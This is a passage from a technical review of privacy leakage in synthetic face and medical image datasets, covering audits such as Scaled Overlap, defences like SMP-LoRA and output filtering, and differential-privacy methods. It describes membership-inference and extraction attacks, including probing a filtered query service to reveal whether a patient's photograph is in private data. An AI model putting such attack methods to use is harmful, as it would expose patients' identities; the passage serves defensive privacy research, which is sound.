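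The leaked DCFace pictures were easy to find among the 100 most similar pairs, even though Kim and colleagues had generated 200,000 identity faces and discarded any with a similarity above 0.3 to somebody in CASIA-WebFace. They applied this filter before the second model combined the faces with real CASIA-WebFace photographs that supplied the style, so a match in the finished dataset could come from that model's weights or from the style photograph. Comparing each finished picture with its style photograph would help separate the two explanations, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not run that test.

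The researchers acknowledge that many of the closest pairs were poor evidence. Recognisers make more mistakes with children, and people also struggle to tell whether two pictures show the same child. This mattered most for generators trained on FFHQ, which contains many young children. Some synthetic images contained no face, and some pairs did not look like the same person to the observers. The researchers excluded all of these, so the result depends on human judgement. They do not report how many people were exposed, so their study establishes that leaks exist but not how common they are.

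### Matches with people the generator never saw

The recogniser matched almost every synthetic picture to the person in some training photograph, at a threshold that accepts only 0.01% of pairs of strangers. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warn against treating all these matches as leaks. At that rate, a synthetic face that resembled nobody in particular would still match about 49 of the 494,414 photographs by chance. The actual number depends on the recogniser and the photographs, but a single match is weak evidence of a leak.

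Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, tested the method on nine synthetic datasets with five face recognition models, at a threshold that wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of different people. Every image in one dataset, SynFace, matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, although SynFace's generator was trained only on FFHQ. The researchers call such matches phantom leakage.

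The results also depended on the choice of recogniser. When HyperFace, another synthetic set, was compared with the celebrity photographs in CelebA, one recogniser flagged 0.3% of its pictures and another flagged 97.4%. Pairs of real photographs of different people in CASIA-WebFace often exceeded the threshold too, and the closest pairs were more alike than the synthetic faces and their nearest real matches.

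### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore measure synthetic faces against the natural resemblance between strangers. Their method has three steps:

1. For each synthetic face, find the most similar real face and record the similarity.
2. For each real face, find the most similar photograph of a different person and record the similarity.
3. Compare the two sets of similarities, averaged over the five recognisers.

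The result is a score called Scaled Overlap (SO):

SO = 100 · ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

Here f_S is the distribution of similarities from the first step, and F_R(x) is the share of similarities from the second step that fall below x. SO is the probability, as a percentage, that a random synthetic face is closer to its nearest real face than a random real face is to the nearest face of a different person. At 50, synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another. A higher score suggests leakage.

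The researchers calculate SO for single images and for identities. For the identity score, they first average the embeddings of all the images of each person. The table gives some of their results.

| Synthetic dataset | Real dataset | Connection | SO by identity | SO by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Source images | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | Generator's training set | 44.4 | 19.3 |
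| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Training set and identity labels | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Training set and identity labels | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training set and style photographs | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | Part of the training set | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | None | 20.8 | 13.0 |

CemiFace leaked far more about the people in its source images than about the people in its generator's training set. This comparison isn't possible for SFace2 and IDNet, because their GANs were trained on CASIA-WebFace and conditioned on its identity labels, so training and conditioning involved the same real people.

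A score below 50 can still reflect weight leakage. The five synthetic datasets with no connection to CASIA-WebFace scored between 5.1 and 20.8 against it by identity, so CemiFace's 44.4 suggests that some identity information also leaked from training. Part of the difference may come from celebrities who appear in both CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M.

SO can also miss leaks that affect only a few people, because it describes a whole dataset. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real photographs into HyperFace and found that the score rose in proportion to the share of real photographs. By that rule, replacing 1% of HyperFace's 640,000 pictures with exact copies of WebFace4M photographs would raise its image score only from 14.7 to about 15.6, so the dataset would look safe despite containing 6,400 real photographs. The researchers recommend inspecting the most similar pairs directly to find individual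 leaks.

### What CemiFace leaked

Part of the CemiFace leak requires no attack. The dataset has 55 pictures of each invented person, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the last five are copies of the real source image. DCFace had introduced this practice, repeating a synthetic identity face five times so that recognisers would learn it more firmly. CemiFace repeated real faces instead, so anyone who downloads the dataset has photographs of about 10,000 real people.

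Borsukiewicz and colleagues missed the copied photographs in their 2025 review. They noticed the repeated files but described them as deliberate label noise. They checked for leakage only against CASIA-WebFace, with one recogniser, whereas the copied photographs came from WebFace4M. An auditor therefore needs to check synthetic images against the source images as well as the generator's training set.

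The leak remained after the researchers removed the copies. They report an SO of 0.89 by identity and 0.49 by image, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 89 and 49 on the table's scale. The image scores support this reading, because five copies scoring 100 and 50 other pictures averaging 49 would give the full set a score of (50 × 49 + 5 × 100) / 55, or 53.6, close to the reported 53.7.

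Without the copies, a single CemiFace picture is typically no closer to a real photograph than photographs of different people are to each other. But the average of one invented person's 50 pictures is usually much closer to a real person than strangers are to each other. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the pictures mainly leak a person's identity rather than the appearance of a particular photograph.

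Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose each of the 50 pictures has a similarity of 0.3 to the source image, and the remaining parts of their embeddings are unrelated to one another. Averaging the embeddings cancels most of the unrelated parts, and the average has a similarity of 0.91 to the source. Real embeddings would not cancel this well, but the example shows how pictures that each pass a similarity check could together identify the source. A hospital that publishes several pictures made from each photograph should therefore also average their embeddings in its audit.

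CemiFace's training loss may explain why the generator kept the source person's identity even at m = 0. At high noise levels, the loss pushes the similarity towards m, but as the noise falls it increasingly pushes it towards 1, which means the same person. The generator also receives the source's complete embedding at every step. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The recogniser that computed the embeddings could also have passed on information about WebFace4M. This is less likely to be the main cause, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues list WebFace4M as one possible basis for DCFace's recogniser too, and DCFace scored only 45.3 against WebFace4M by identity.

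Sun and colleagues had already made a version of CemiFace that replaced the real source images with synthetic faces from DCFace's first stage. Auditing that version would show how much of the leak came from the real sources. Average accuracy fell only from 91.64% to 91.49% with the synthetic sources, which suggests that the developers gained very little from using real people's photographs.

### Building identities away from real people

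Some developers avoid real source images by choosing the embeddings themselves. A face recogniser normally keeps one reference vector, or prototype, for each person and learns to place that person's photographs near it and away from the others. *VIGFace* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2024) adds prototypes for people who do not exist. Because these invented people have no photographs, VIGFace creates embeddings for them by adding random noise to each prototype, with a spread that matches real people's embeddings. Training then pushes the invented prototypes away from the real ones until their similarity is close to zero, as it is between most strangers.

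A diffusion model then learns to turn prototypes into faces, using the real people's prototypes and photographs. Given an invented prototype, it generates the face of a new person. The researchers claim these faces are "clearly differentiated from existing individuals". In their test, the invented people were less similar to their nearest match in CASIA-WebFace than the real people in that dataset were to one another.

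This comparison is sensible and similar to Scaled Overlap, but it does not justify a guarantee. It covers only CASIA-WebFace and shows what is typical, so it could miss a few close copies. The diffusion model learned from real photographs and could still leak them through its weights. It can also generate new pictures of the real people in its training set when given their prototypes, so publishing the model and the prototypes would be much riskier than publishing the invented faces. The 2026 audit did not include VIGFace.

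Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's HyperFace arranges synthetic identities so that their embeddings are far apart, then generates several images of each. It is meant to separate the synthetic identities from one another, which does not necessarily separate them from real people. *Improving biometric privacy with generative AI*, a page from the developers' research institute, Idiap, appears to describe the same method and claims that using synthetic faces eliminates the risk of exposing real identities.

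In the audit, HyperFace's identity scores were 0.0 against CelebA, 14.2 against WebFace4M and 15.5 against FFHQ, all of which its generator had trained on. These averages are far below CemiFace's 93.3, but they do not rule out individual copies. The 2025 review could neither confirm nor rule out leakage in HyperFace, and reported that the most worrying matches were pictures of children, for which recognisers are least reliable.

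Choosing invented identities does not have to reduce accuracy. For datasets of 500,000 images, the review gives average accuracies of 92.6% for VIGFace, 92.3% for CemiFace and 89.5% for HyperFace. HyperFace's lower accuracy suggests its faces may be less like real photographs, which could also partly explain its low leakage scores.

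## Defences that change conditioning, training or filtering

A hospital that publishes image-conditioned synthetic data can protect patients when choosing the conditioning input, training the generator, and selecting which images to release. The table lists the common defences in that order. Most address only one leakage route, so a hospital that both fine-tunes on patients' photographs and conditions on them usually needs more than one defence.

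| Defence | What it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Captions or labels in place of photographs | Conditioning leakage | Weight leakage, and whatever the caption mentions |
| Public or invented source images | Conditioning leakage from patients | Weight leakage |
| Higher strength, or noise on embeddings | Conditioning leakage | Weight leakage, and evidence that adds up across images |
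| Mixing several patients' embeddings | Each patient's share of the conditioning | Weight leakage, and patients in small or overlapping groups |
| Removing duplicates, stopping early, low LoRA rank | Weight leakage | Conditioning leakage, and unusual photographs |
| Fine-tuning against an attack | Attacks like the one used in training | Other attacks, and conditioning leakage |
| Deleting outputs close to private photographs | Near-copies from either route | Matches the filter cannot detect |
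| Checks during sampling | Prompts that return a stored photograph | Partial traces, and anyone who has the weights |

### Changing what steers the generator

If a hospital conditions the generator on text instead of a photograph, the conditioning can leak only what the text mentions. Zhao and Zhang's attack did little better than guessing on images made this way, but the weights can still leak. In the benchmark by Chung and colleagues, the skin cancer prompts contained only disease names, and a choice among three diseases carries about 1.6 bits. An attack on the synthetic images still identified 7.8% to 9.8% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, depending on the LoRA rank, so nearly all of that leakage must have come from the weights.

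Using text prompts did not reduce accuracy there. Classifiers trained on the generated images were up to 74.6% accurate, compared with 73.4% for those trained on real photographs. This result depended on fine-tuning the generator, because images from an unmodified generator prompted with class names usually make much poorer training data. The hospital therefore has to accept either lower accuracy or possible leakage from the fine-tuned weights.

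Another option is to keep image conditioning but use photographs of other people. Zhao and Zhang tested this in dataset distillation. With the MTT algorithm, starting from public instead of private images lowered accuracy only from 81.81% to 80.42%, and the share of canaries identified fell from 1.51% to 0.18%. With distribution matching, accuracy fell by nine points when starting from public images and by twelve when starting from random noise. CemiFace lost only 0.15 points when synthetic faces replaced real ones. Where a public archive of similar photographs exists, a hospital should probably try this first.

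Raising the strength of image-to-image generation cut leakage from the CelebA images by almost two-thirds and lowered F1 by about four points, but it does not reduce leakage from the weights. On X-rays, classifiers trained on the images exposed 40.6% of members at strength 0.6 and 45.6% at full strength. The results varied too much between the two halves of the data to tell which strength was worse, but there is no sign that raising it helped.

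Adding noise to a photograph's embedding works on the same principle, so the formula used earlier for image-to-image generation also gives an upper bound on the information that gets through. If the embedding has 768 numbers and the hospital adds noise a fifth as large as their typical spread, similar to the λ = 0.2 recommended in Diffusion Inversion, up to about 1,800 bits could get through. Lowering the bound to 13 bits, enough to pick out one of 8,012 photographs, would require noise about 6.5 times the spread. Mild noise adds variety to the images but cannot guarantee privacy. To guarantee it, the hospital has to calibrate the noise as differential privacy requires.

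Averaging more patients' embeddings makes the result less similar to each one, but only slowly. If m embeddings have the same length and are mutually orthogonal, their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√m to each of them. With four patients the similarity is 0.5, and it takes 12 to bring it below 0.3, the cut-off DCFace used to discard faces too close to a real person. Patients with the same disease have more similar embeddings, so the average would be closer to each of them.

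Averages also leak information when groups overlap. Anyone who knows the average and all but one of its embeddings can find the missing one by subtraction, and two groups that differ by a single patient reveal that patient in the same way. The hospital should therefore put each patient in one fixed group and use that group for every image. Averaging may greatly reduce image quality, since in the Diffusion Inversion experiments only a third of the results were plausible when a second image contributed a 40% share.

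### Several images from one photograph

Chung and colleagues hypothesise that three synthetic images per photograph dilute its influence. They did not compare three images with one, and they leave larger numbers to future work.

Dilution could plausibly protect against an attacker who targets only the classifier, because a classifier trained on three images of the same lesion with different incidental details should be less likely to memorise any of those details. But an attacker who has the images gains evidence from each one. If each image had an independent 5% chance of clearly showing the patient's tattoo, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 14% with three images and 64% with 20. Resmini and colleagues' results are evidence against dilution even when only the classifier is attacked.

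A hospital can make many images without raising the information ceiling if it adds the noise only once. Image-to-image generation normally adds fresh noise to the photograph for every output, so ten images at strength 0.75 could together reveal up to 5,600 bits. If the hospital instead noises the photograph once and generates all ten images from that copy, with a sampler that adds fresh noise at later steps, everything they reveal about the photograph through conditioning comes from the one copy, and the ceiling stays at 690 bits. The same applies to a noisy embedding. This follows from the data processing inequality, not from an experiment, and the images would probably vary less, which could lower accuracy.

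### Limiting what the weights store

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, removing near-duplicates before training cut the number of extracted CIFAR-10 images by about a quarter. However, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that removing duplicates can also weaken privacy, because whether one person's image is kept then depends on other people's images. Suppose a hospital accepts outside contributions to its archive of skin photographs and deletes every picture that has a near-copy. An adversary could submit a slightly altered copy of a photograph they suspect is in the archive, then test whether the generator learned the copy. If the generator did not learn it, the original was probably in the archive. A hospital that uses only its own photographs avoids this attack.

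Stopping training early need not cost any accuracy if the hospital tracks memorisation directly and stops before it begins.

A low LoRA rank limits how much the fine-tuned weights can store, but the evidence that this reduces leakage is mixed. On X-rays, a low rank greatly reduced leakage from the synthetic images, but classifiers trained on those images exposed more members at rank 16 (57.5%) than at rank 256 (51.2%). On faces and skin cancers, rank made little difference to leakage from the synthetic images.

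### Fine-tuning against an attack

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, fine-tune Stable Diffusion while a second network tries to recognise its training images. This attack network, h, takes the generator's loss on an image and outputs the probability that the image was in the training set. Its gain is

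G = ½ · (average of log h over members) + ½ · (average of log(1 − h) over non-members)

A network that guesses has a gain of about −0.69, and a perfect one has a gain of 0. The first version of the defence trains the LoRA matrices A and B to minimise the ordinary training loss L plus the gain of the best attack:

min over A, B of [ L + λ · max over h of G ]

Training alternates between strengthening the attack and adjusting the generator to defeat it, and λ sets how much privacy counts. This version stopped the attack but ruined the pictures. On a set of Pokémon images, FID was 2.10, compared with 0.20 for ordinary LoRA (lower is better). The researchers traced the problem to wild swings in the gradient of the privacy term. Their stable version, SMP-LoRA, divides by that term instead:

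min over A, B of [ L / (1 − λ · max over h of G) ]

The division makes the privacy term's gradient about 500 times smaller on average, and FID improved to 0.32. On the Pokémon images, the attack was 82.3% accurate against ordinary LoRA and 52.0% accurate against SMP-LoRA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Luo and colleagues tested the defence mainly with an attack that uses the generator's loss, like the one in training. Chung and colleagues compared the private photographs with the synthetic images. The table shows the share of members identified, with λ at 0.05, the value Luo and colleagues prefer. The ranges cover five LoRA ranks.

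| Private images | Tested by | Attack | Ordinary LoRA | SMP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Luo and colleagues | Generator's loss, 5% FPR | 66.8% | 1.7% |
| Everyday photographs | Luo and colleagues | Generator's loss, 5% FPR | 68.5% | 4.1% |
| Faces | Chung and colleagues | Similarity to synthetic images, 1% FPR | 7.3–8.7% | 16.5% |
| Skin cancers | Chung and colleagues | Similarity to synthetic images, 1% FPR | 7.8–9.8% | 12.2% |
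| X-rays | Chung and colleagues | Similarity to synthetic images, 1% FPR | 4.0–24.0% | 73.5% |

SMP-LoRA nearly defeated the attack it was trained against, but its images leaked more than those from ordinary LoRA. The training penalises differences in loss and does not measure whether the generated images resemble private ones. The X-ray row deserves some caution, because classifiers trained on the SMP-LoRA images also outperformed those trained on real X-rays (a diagnostic AUC of 0.742 against 0.692). This is surprising, and Chung and colleagues do not explain it.

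The 1.7% in the first row is not perfect privacy either. Guessing would identify 5% of members, so the people the attack accuses are about three times as likely to be non-members as members, which helps an adversary rule people out. The objective may cause this, because when Luo and colleagues update the generator's weights, they compute the gain only on the private images, all of which are members. Training therefore rewards the generator for making members look like non-members, when ideally the attack could not distinguish the two.

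A larger λ helped slightly on skin cancers. With λ at 0.5, the synthetic images exposed 6.9% of members and the classifier was 73.7% accurate, compared with 7.8% and 74.6% for the best LoRA setting. With λ at 1.0, exposure fell to 5.7% and accuracy to 70.1%. On X-rays, the whole procedure took 22.4 hours on a GPU, compared with 6.8 hours for ordinary LoRA.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that SMP-LoRA mainly defends against attacks that use the loss. In their tests, an attack that uses the generator's gradients was right 63.5% of the time against SMP-LoRA, down from 92.4% against ordinary LoRA.

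### Filtering the output

A filter deletes synthetic images that are too close to a private photograph, however the information leaked. Its effectiveness depends on how it measures closeness. A filter that compares pixels may miss a match between two X-rays of the same patient because their contrast differs, even though the ribs match. One that relies on a network trained to recognise lesions may miss a matching tattoo. Timing also matters, since copies reached DCFace's dataset after its developers had filtered the faces.

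Fernandez, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Distillation*, built their filter around patient identity. They used a network that judges whether two X-rays show the same person, which was right for 99.16% of real test pairs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model, the teacher, on 40,960 chest X-rays and the radiologists' summaries.
2. Generate ten X-rays from each summary and delete any that the network matches to the real X-ray behind that summary.
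3. Keep the remaining image that best fits each summary.
4. Train a second diffusion model, the student, on the kept images alone, and release the student.

The network matched 4.24% of the teacher's images to patients, and 1.34% of the student's. A classifier trained on real X-rays had a diagnostic AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.830 for one trained on the teacher's images and 0.810 for one trained on the student's. For a hospital that conditions generation on photographs, a student prompted only with text would also put a model between the source images and the release.

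The student still produced matches even though the filter had removed every match from its training set. Some may be false positives, since the network misclassifies 0.84% of real pairs, and others may come from resemblances too weak for the filter to detect. Tightening the threshold would probably not help, because values from 0.05 to 0.90 gave similar results.

The experiment has two larger weaknesses. The same network filtered the images and measured the filter's success, so both steps would miss any type of resemblance that the network cannot detect. The filter also compared each image only with the X-ray corresponding to its own summary, so it could let through a copy of another patient's X-ray.

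Filtering may also remove the images that doctors most need. Fernandez and colleagues suspect that it deletes rare presentations of disease, which would explain part of the lost accuracy. Of the ten summaries that led to the most matches, nine described collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs or lung opacity. These conditions were also less common in the first 1% of the data, which may be why a model trained on that 1% produced fewer matches than one trained on all of it. Models trained on less data usually produce more matches.

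A filter can also reveal the private data it is meant to protect. Suppose the hospital offers its generator as a query service that refuses to return any image too close to a private photograph. An adversary can upload a photograph they suspect is in the private data and request image-to-image generation at very low strength, which should return a near-copy. If the service refuses, the photograph is almost certainly in the private data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* reports that output filters can make membership inference nearly perfect.

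Publishing a fixed set of images gives the adversary less to probe, but missing images can still leak information. If a hospital publishes ten images for every caption except one, which has only two, a reader can infer that the filter removed the other eight for being too close to a real photograph. The hospital can avoid this by generating replacements until every caption has the same number of images.

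### Checks during sampling

The attack on Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* flagged captions that kept producing the same picture from different starting noise. A hospital can run the same check on its own prompts and reword or drop any that are flagged. The check takes extra computing time and should catch prompts that return a whole stored photograph, but it would probably miss a tattoo that appears in only a few of the generated pictures.

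The one direct comparison of guidance scales gives no evidence that lowering the scale reduces leakage, although it might, since guidance pushes each picture towards its condition. Chung and colleagues varied the scale from 1.0 to 7.0 for Textual Inversion, which learns an embedding and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The attack on the images identified 11.8% to 13.4% of members on faces and 4.4% to 5.3% on skin cancers, with no trend in either. Changing the scale could have a different effect on a generator whose weights have memorised photographs.

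These checks protect only the images that the hospital makes itself. Anyone with the weights can sample without the checks or alter the model first, as Li and colleagues did when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own pictures of celebrities. When they also had a few genuine training images, the average number of images extracted per celebrity rose from 15.8 to 44.8. They point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, so such a service could face the same attack.

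### Why passing one attack proves little

SMP-LoRA follows a pattern that Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found in five classifier defences. They rebuilt each on CIFAR-10, tuned it for privacy while keeping accuracy at 88% or more, and attacked it with methods suited to its design. The table gives the share of members identified at an FPR of 0.1% for four of the five.

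| Defence | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP scrambles the classifier's confidences | 2.1%, using the confidences | Almost three times as high, using only the predicted labels |
| Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels | 5.8%, attacking the finished classifier | Up to 65%, attacking the inner network with unusual images |
| SELENA teaches each image using only models that never saw it | 13.8%, with mislabelled images | 52.7%, with mislabelled images that had a duplicate |
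| Data-free distillation trains a student on synthetic images | Among the lowest of the five, with ordinary images | 72.2%, with mislabelled images |

Each defence blocked the signal that the weaker test measured but left another exposed. HAMP hid the classifier's confidence, but an adversary could still measure how often it classified altered versions of a photograph correctly. SELENA's developers proved that it leaks nothing about an image when queried on that image alone, but the proof did not cover near-duplicates. A model that was not trained on one photograph of a lesion may have been trained on another of the same lesion, and the skin archive contains many such pairs.

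The canaries used to test a defence also have to suit it. Mislabelled images exposed little leakage from self-supervised learning, which hardly uses labels, but unusual images exposed a lot. Zhao and Zhang's reassuring result for text-only generation has the same limitation because it relies on mislabelled images.

Testing on ordinary images understates the risk to the most exposed ones, even with a strong attack. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models to measure leakage for each CIFAR-10 image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate was 4% overall but 99.9% for the most exposed image. To show how averages can mislead, they describe a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the dataset. With N people tested, an attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 1/N. For 8,012 patients, that is about 0.01 percentage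 points, so the scheme would pass a standard test while revealing whether that one patient is in the dataset.

Aerni and colleagues also compared the defences with DP-SGD, using so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. At 91% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed less than a fifth as many canaries as any other defence of similar accuracy, but it stopped giving reasonable protection when they raised its accuracy to about 92%. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a classifier may have to memorise rare training images to recognise rare cases. If that holds for skin lesions, a classifier may have to memorise some of the 92 photographs of a disease like dermatofibroma to gain the last few points of accuracy on it.

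## Differential privacy and other formal guarantees

The defences described so far reduce the success of particular attacks, and a better attack may defeat them. Differential privacy (DP) limits the success of every attack, including those not yet invented. This limit holds only if the privacy calculation includes every use of the private photographs, and image-conditioned generation makes it easy to leave one out.

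### Using a photograph twice

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a generator on its skin photographs using DP-SGD with an epsilon of 1. It can then publish the weights, generate any number of pictures and train classifiers on them, and epsilon stays at 1. This is because of post-processing, the rule that further computation on a differentially private result causes no additional privacy loss. As Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *From Easy to Hard++*, the further computation must depend only on that result.

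A generator prompted with the word "melanoma" meets the condition, but one that starts from the forearm photograph does not, because the photograph enters the computation again after training, without the noise that would hide it. At very low strength, the output is nearly a copy of the photograph, however private the weights are. A public generator that never saw the patients' data has an epsilon of 0 for them, the best possible guarantee, yet it would still reproduce the tattoo and the hospital number.

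Captions cause the same problem. One method in the benchmark by Chung and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's attention layers with DP-SGD and, for the face dataset, generated images from captions that BLIP-2 had written for the private photographs. The noise protected the weights but not the captions. Chung and colleagues measured leakage with attacks and did not offer epsilon as a guarantee for the images. A hospital that copied this pipeline and quoted the training epsilon for its images would be making a false claim.

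To restore the guarantee, the hospital would have to make the conditioning step differentially private too and add its privacy budget to the training budget, but doing this for a single photograph destroys nearly all of the useful information in it.

### What it costs to hide one photograph

The usual way to release a list of numbers privately is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds random noise to each number. For an epsilon below 1, the classical formula for the noise's standard deviation is

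σ = Δ · √(2 · ln(1.25/delta)) / epsilon

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the furthest the list can move when one photograph replaces another. Take an embedding of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. Two such embeddings can point in opposite directions, so Δ is 2. With an epsilon of 0.9 and a delta of 0.00001, σ is about 10.8. Noise of that size in all 768 numbers forms a vector about 300 times longer than the embedding it hides.

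The noisy embedding carries at most about 0.006 bits about the photograph, by the information formula used earlier for image-to-image generation, while picking out one of 8,012 photographs takes about 13 bits. A looser privacy budget does not help much, because even at an epsilon of 10, a tighter formula for the noise gives a noise vector about 28 times longer than the embedding. The mild noise that developers add to embeddings for variety is roughly 1,500 times smaller than the noise required at an epsilon of 0.9.

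A better method of adding noise cannot remove the conflict between DP and conditioning on a photograph. DP requires the output to look almost the same whichever photograph the hospital used, while conditioning is meant to make the output depend on that photograph.

If the hospital averages the embeddings of 1,000 photographs, replacing one photograph moves the average by at most 2/1,000, so the noise vector shrinks to a length of about 0.3. The average embedding of similar photographs keeps most of its length, so the generator can now follow it despite the noise. By the post-processing rule, the hospital can generate any number of images from that one noisy average without weakening the privacy guarantee.

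Smaller groups need much more noise. In the skin-lesion set, the noise vector would have a length of about 0.06 for the 5,364 common moles and 3.2 for the 92 dermatofibromas, more than three times the longest possible signal. Protecting five photographs from one patient together, rather than each separately, would take five times as much noise.

Image-to-image generation already adds Gaussian noise, so its privacy budget can be calculated. Suppose the hospital caps the length of each compressed photograph at 128, a typical length for Stable Diffusion's grid of 16,384 numbers. At the same delta, a single image generated at strength 0.75 has an epsilon of more than 2,000, and at strength 1.0 epsilon is still more than 200. These figures come from combining the Gaussian formula with the model's noise schedule. No experiment has tested them, but no reasonable correction would make the guarantee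 useful.

### Training the generator with DP-SGD

Methods that give both a guarantee and usable pictures publish only what many photographs have in common. DP-SGD does this by clipping each photograph's gradient and adding noise to the sum. A diffusion model trained from random weights needs thousands of these noisy steps to learn even rough shapes and colours.

Gong and colleagues' method, FETA-Pro, spends a little of the budget on simple summaries first, so that DP-SGD starts from a model that already knows the basics. It has three stages:

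1. Average random batches of private images from the same class, add noise to each average and train the diffusion model on these blurry "central images".
2. Compare every private image with a set of random wave patterns, average the results over the dataset and add noise. A small one-step generator learns to produce images with the same averages, which capture texture and edges, and the diffusion model trains on those images.
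3. Fine-tune the diffusion model on the private images with DP-SGD.

All three stages share one total privacy budget. The table compares the method with DPDM, which uses DP-SGD without the first two stages. The accuracy figures are for a classifier trained on the synthetic images and tested on real ones, and a lower FID means better image quality.

| Private images | Method | FID, epsilon 1 | Accuracy, epsilon 1 | FID, epsilon 10 | Accuracy, epsilon 10 |
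|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (45,000, ten classes) | DPDM | 206.4 | 28.9% | 110.1 | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FETA-Pro | 120.4 | 37.9% | 69.0 | 47.0% |
| CelebA faces (162,770, two classes) | DPDM | 153.9 | 74.5% | 28.8 | 91.8% |
| CelebA faces | FETA-Pro | 48.0 | 90.0% | 20.0 | 95.2% |
| Camelyon tissue images (302,436, two classes) | DPDM | 111.9 | 80.6% | 29.2 | 79.5% |
| Camelyon tissue images | FETA-Pro | 31.0 | 84.0% | 20.3 | 84.3% |

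Across five datasets at an epsilon of 1, FETA-Pro's FID was on average 25.7% lower than that of DP-FETA, an earlier method that uses only the central images, and its accuracy was 4.1% higher. The tissue images gave the most encouraging result for medicine, but that dataset has nearly 38 times as many images as the skin-lesion set and only two classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.0% even with the loose budget, compared with 82.64% for the unprotected image-to-image pipeline that Zhao and Zhang audited.

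FETA-Pro uses no public images because, according to Gong and colleagues, a suitable public collection may not exist, and public collections also contain personal information, which the guarantee does not cover. Most alternatives rely on public models, because a model that can already generate images has less to learn from the private photographs.

### Letting private photographs choose among public pictures

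Private Evolution does no training at all. It needs only a public generator that can draw random pictures and make variations of a given picture. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries*, summarise the procedure:

1. Ask the generator for a set of random candidate pictures.
2. For each private photograph, find the most similar candidate and give that candidate one vote.
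3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts.
4. Draw a new set of candidates in proportion to the noisy counts, ask the generator for variations of them and return to step 2.

Private photographs affect the outcome only through their votes. Each photograph casts one vote, so adding or removing a photograph changes a single count by 1, and the sensitivity is 1 regardless of image size. The noise must still grow with the square root of the number of rounds. By the paper's formula, ten rounds at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001 require noise with a standard deviation of about 12 votes on each candidate's count.

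The noise has little effect on a candidate with hundreds of votes. But if a hospital spread its 8,012 skin photographs over 2,000 candidates, the average candidate would get about four votes, and the noise would largely determine the result. The hospital would need far fewer candidates, which would limit the variety of the pictures.

Wang and colleagues' own method evolves captions instead of pictures. A language model writes random captions, a text-to-image model draws a picture from each, and each private photograph counts as a vote for the caption whose picture is closest to it. The language model then writes variations of the winning captions. Counting votes by comparing pictures worked much better on most datasets than comparing captions with captions, lowering FID from 121.90 to 36.52 on screenshots of user interfaces at an epsilon of 1.

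The next table compares this method with Private Evolution on pictures.

| Private images | Private Evolution, epsilon 1 | Evolved captions, epsilon 1 | Private Evolution, epsilon 10 | Evolved captions, epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 40.36 | 26.71 | 41.72 | 27.31 |
| European art | 76.50 | 50.78 | 76.25 | 40.51 |
| User-interface screenshots | 50.45 | 36.52 | 39.28 | 18.76 |
| Cats | 64.62 | 119.74 | 51.00 | 113.92 |

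On faces at an epsilon of 1, evolved captions had an FID of 33.27 and Private Evolution 50.45, while fine-tuning a public diffusion model with DP-SGD gave 57.01. For bedrooms, the scores hardly changed between the two budgets, so the public models limited quality more than the noise did. The method did badly on cats, perhaps because captions describe an individual cat's markings poorly. Wang and colleagues warn that the public models they rely on may also be unable to generate specialised medical images. FID also does not measure whether a classifier trained on the images would learn to recognise a disease.

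The published pipeline begins by captioning every private image with commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini. DP limits what the finished images reveal, but it doesn't cover photographs that a hospital has already sent to another company. The version that compares pictures doesn't use these captions, so the hospital could skip that step, but it would still have to compute the embeddings of its photographs on its own machines.

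### Sampling from noisy clusters

The clustering method of Zhou and colleagues still conditions on embeddings, but not on those of individual patients. They divide the privacy budget into five equal parts. They use one part to group the CLIP embeddings into clusters, one to compute the clusters' noisy means, and one to compute their noisy covariances, which describe how the embeddings spread around each mean. The last two parts are for optional filters that discard poor embeddings and poor images.

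Those filters use the private photographs, as the ones in the previous section did, but here they get part of the privacy budget, so the guarantee covers what their decisions reveal. The hospital repeats the procedure for each class and can draw and decode as many new embeddings as it likes.

The hospital can also skip decoding and publish only the synthetic embeddings. Zhou and colleagues report that a small two-layer network trained on such embeddings matched or beat the best DP classifiers on standard benchmarks, including those trained directly on private data with DP-SGD. They claim only comparable accuracy to the best existing methods for the decoded pictures. A hospital whose partners need a classifier rather than pictures may therefore do better to publish just the embeddings.

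The clusters are guaranteed to be accurate only when the true clusters are well separated, but the privacy guarantee holds either way. However, clustering divides the photographs into smaller groups, which brings back the dermatofibroma problem, because the noise required for privacy is much larger than the mean of a cluster with few members.

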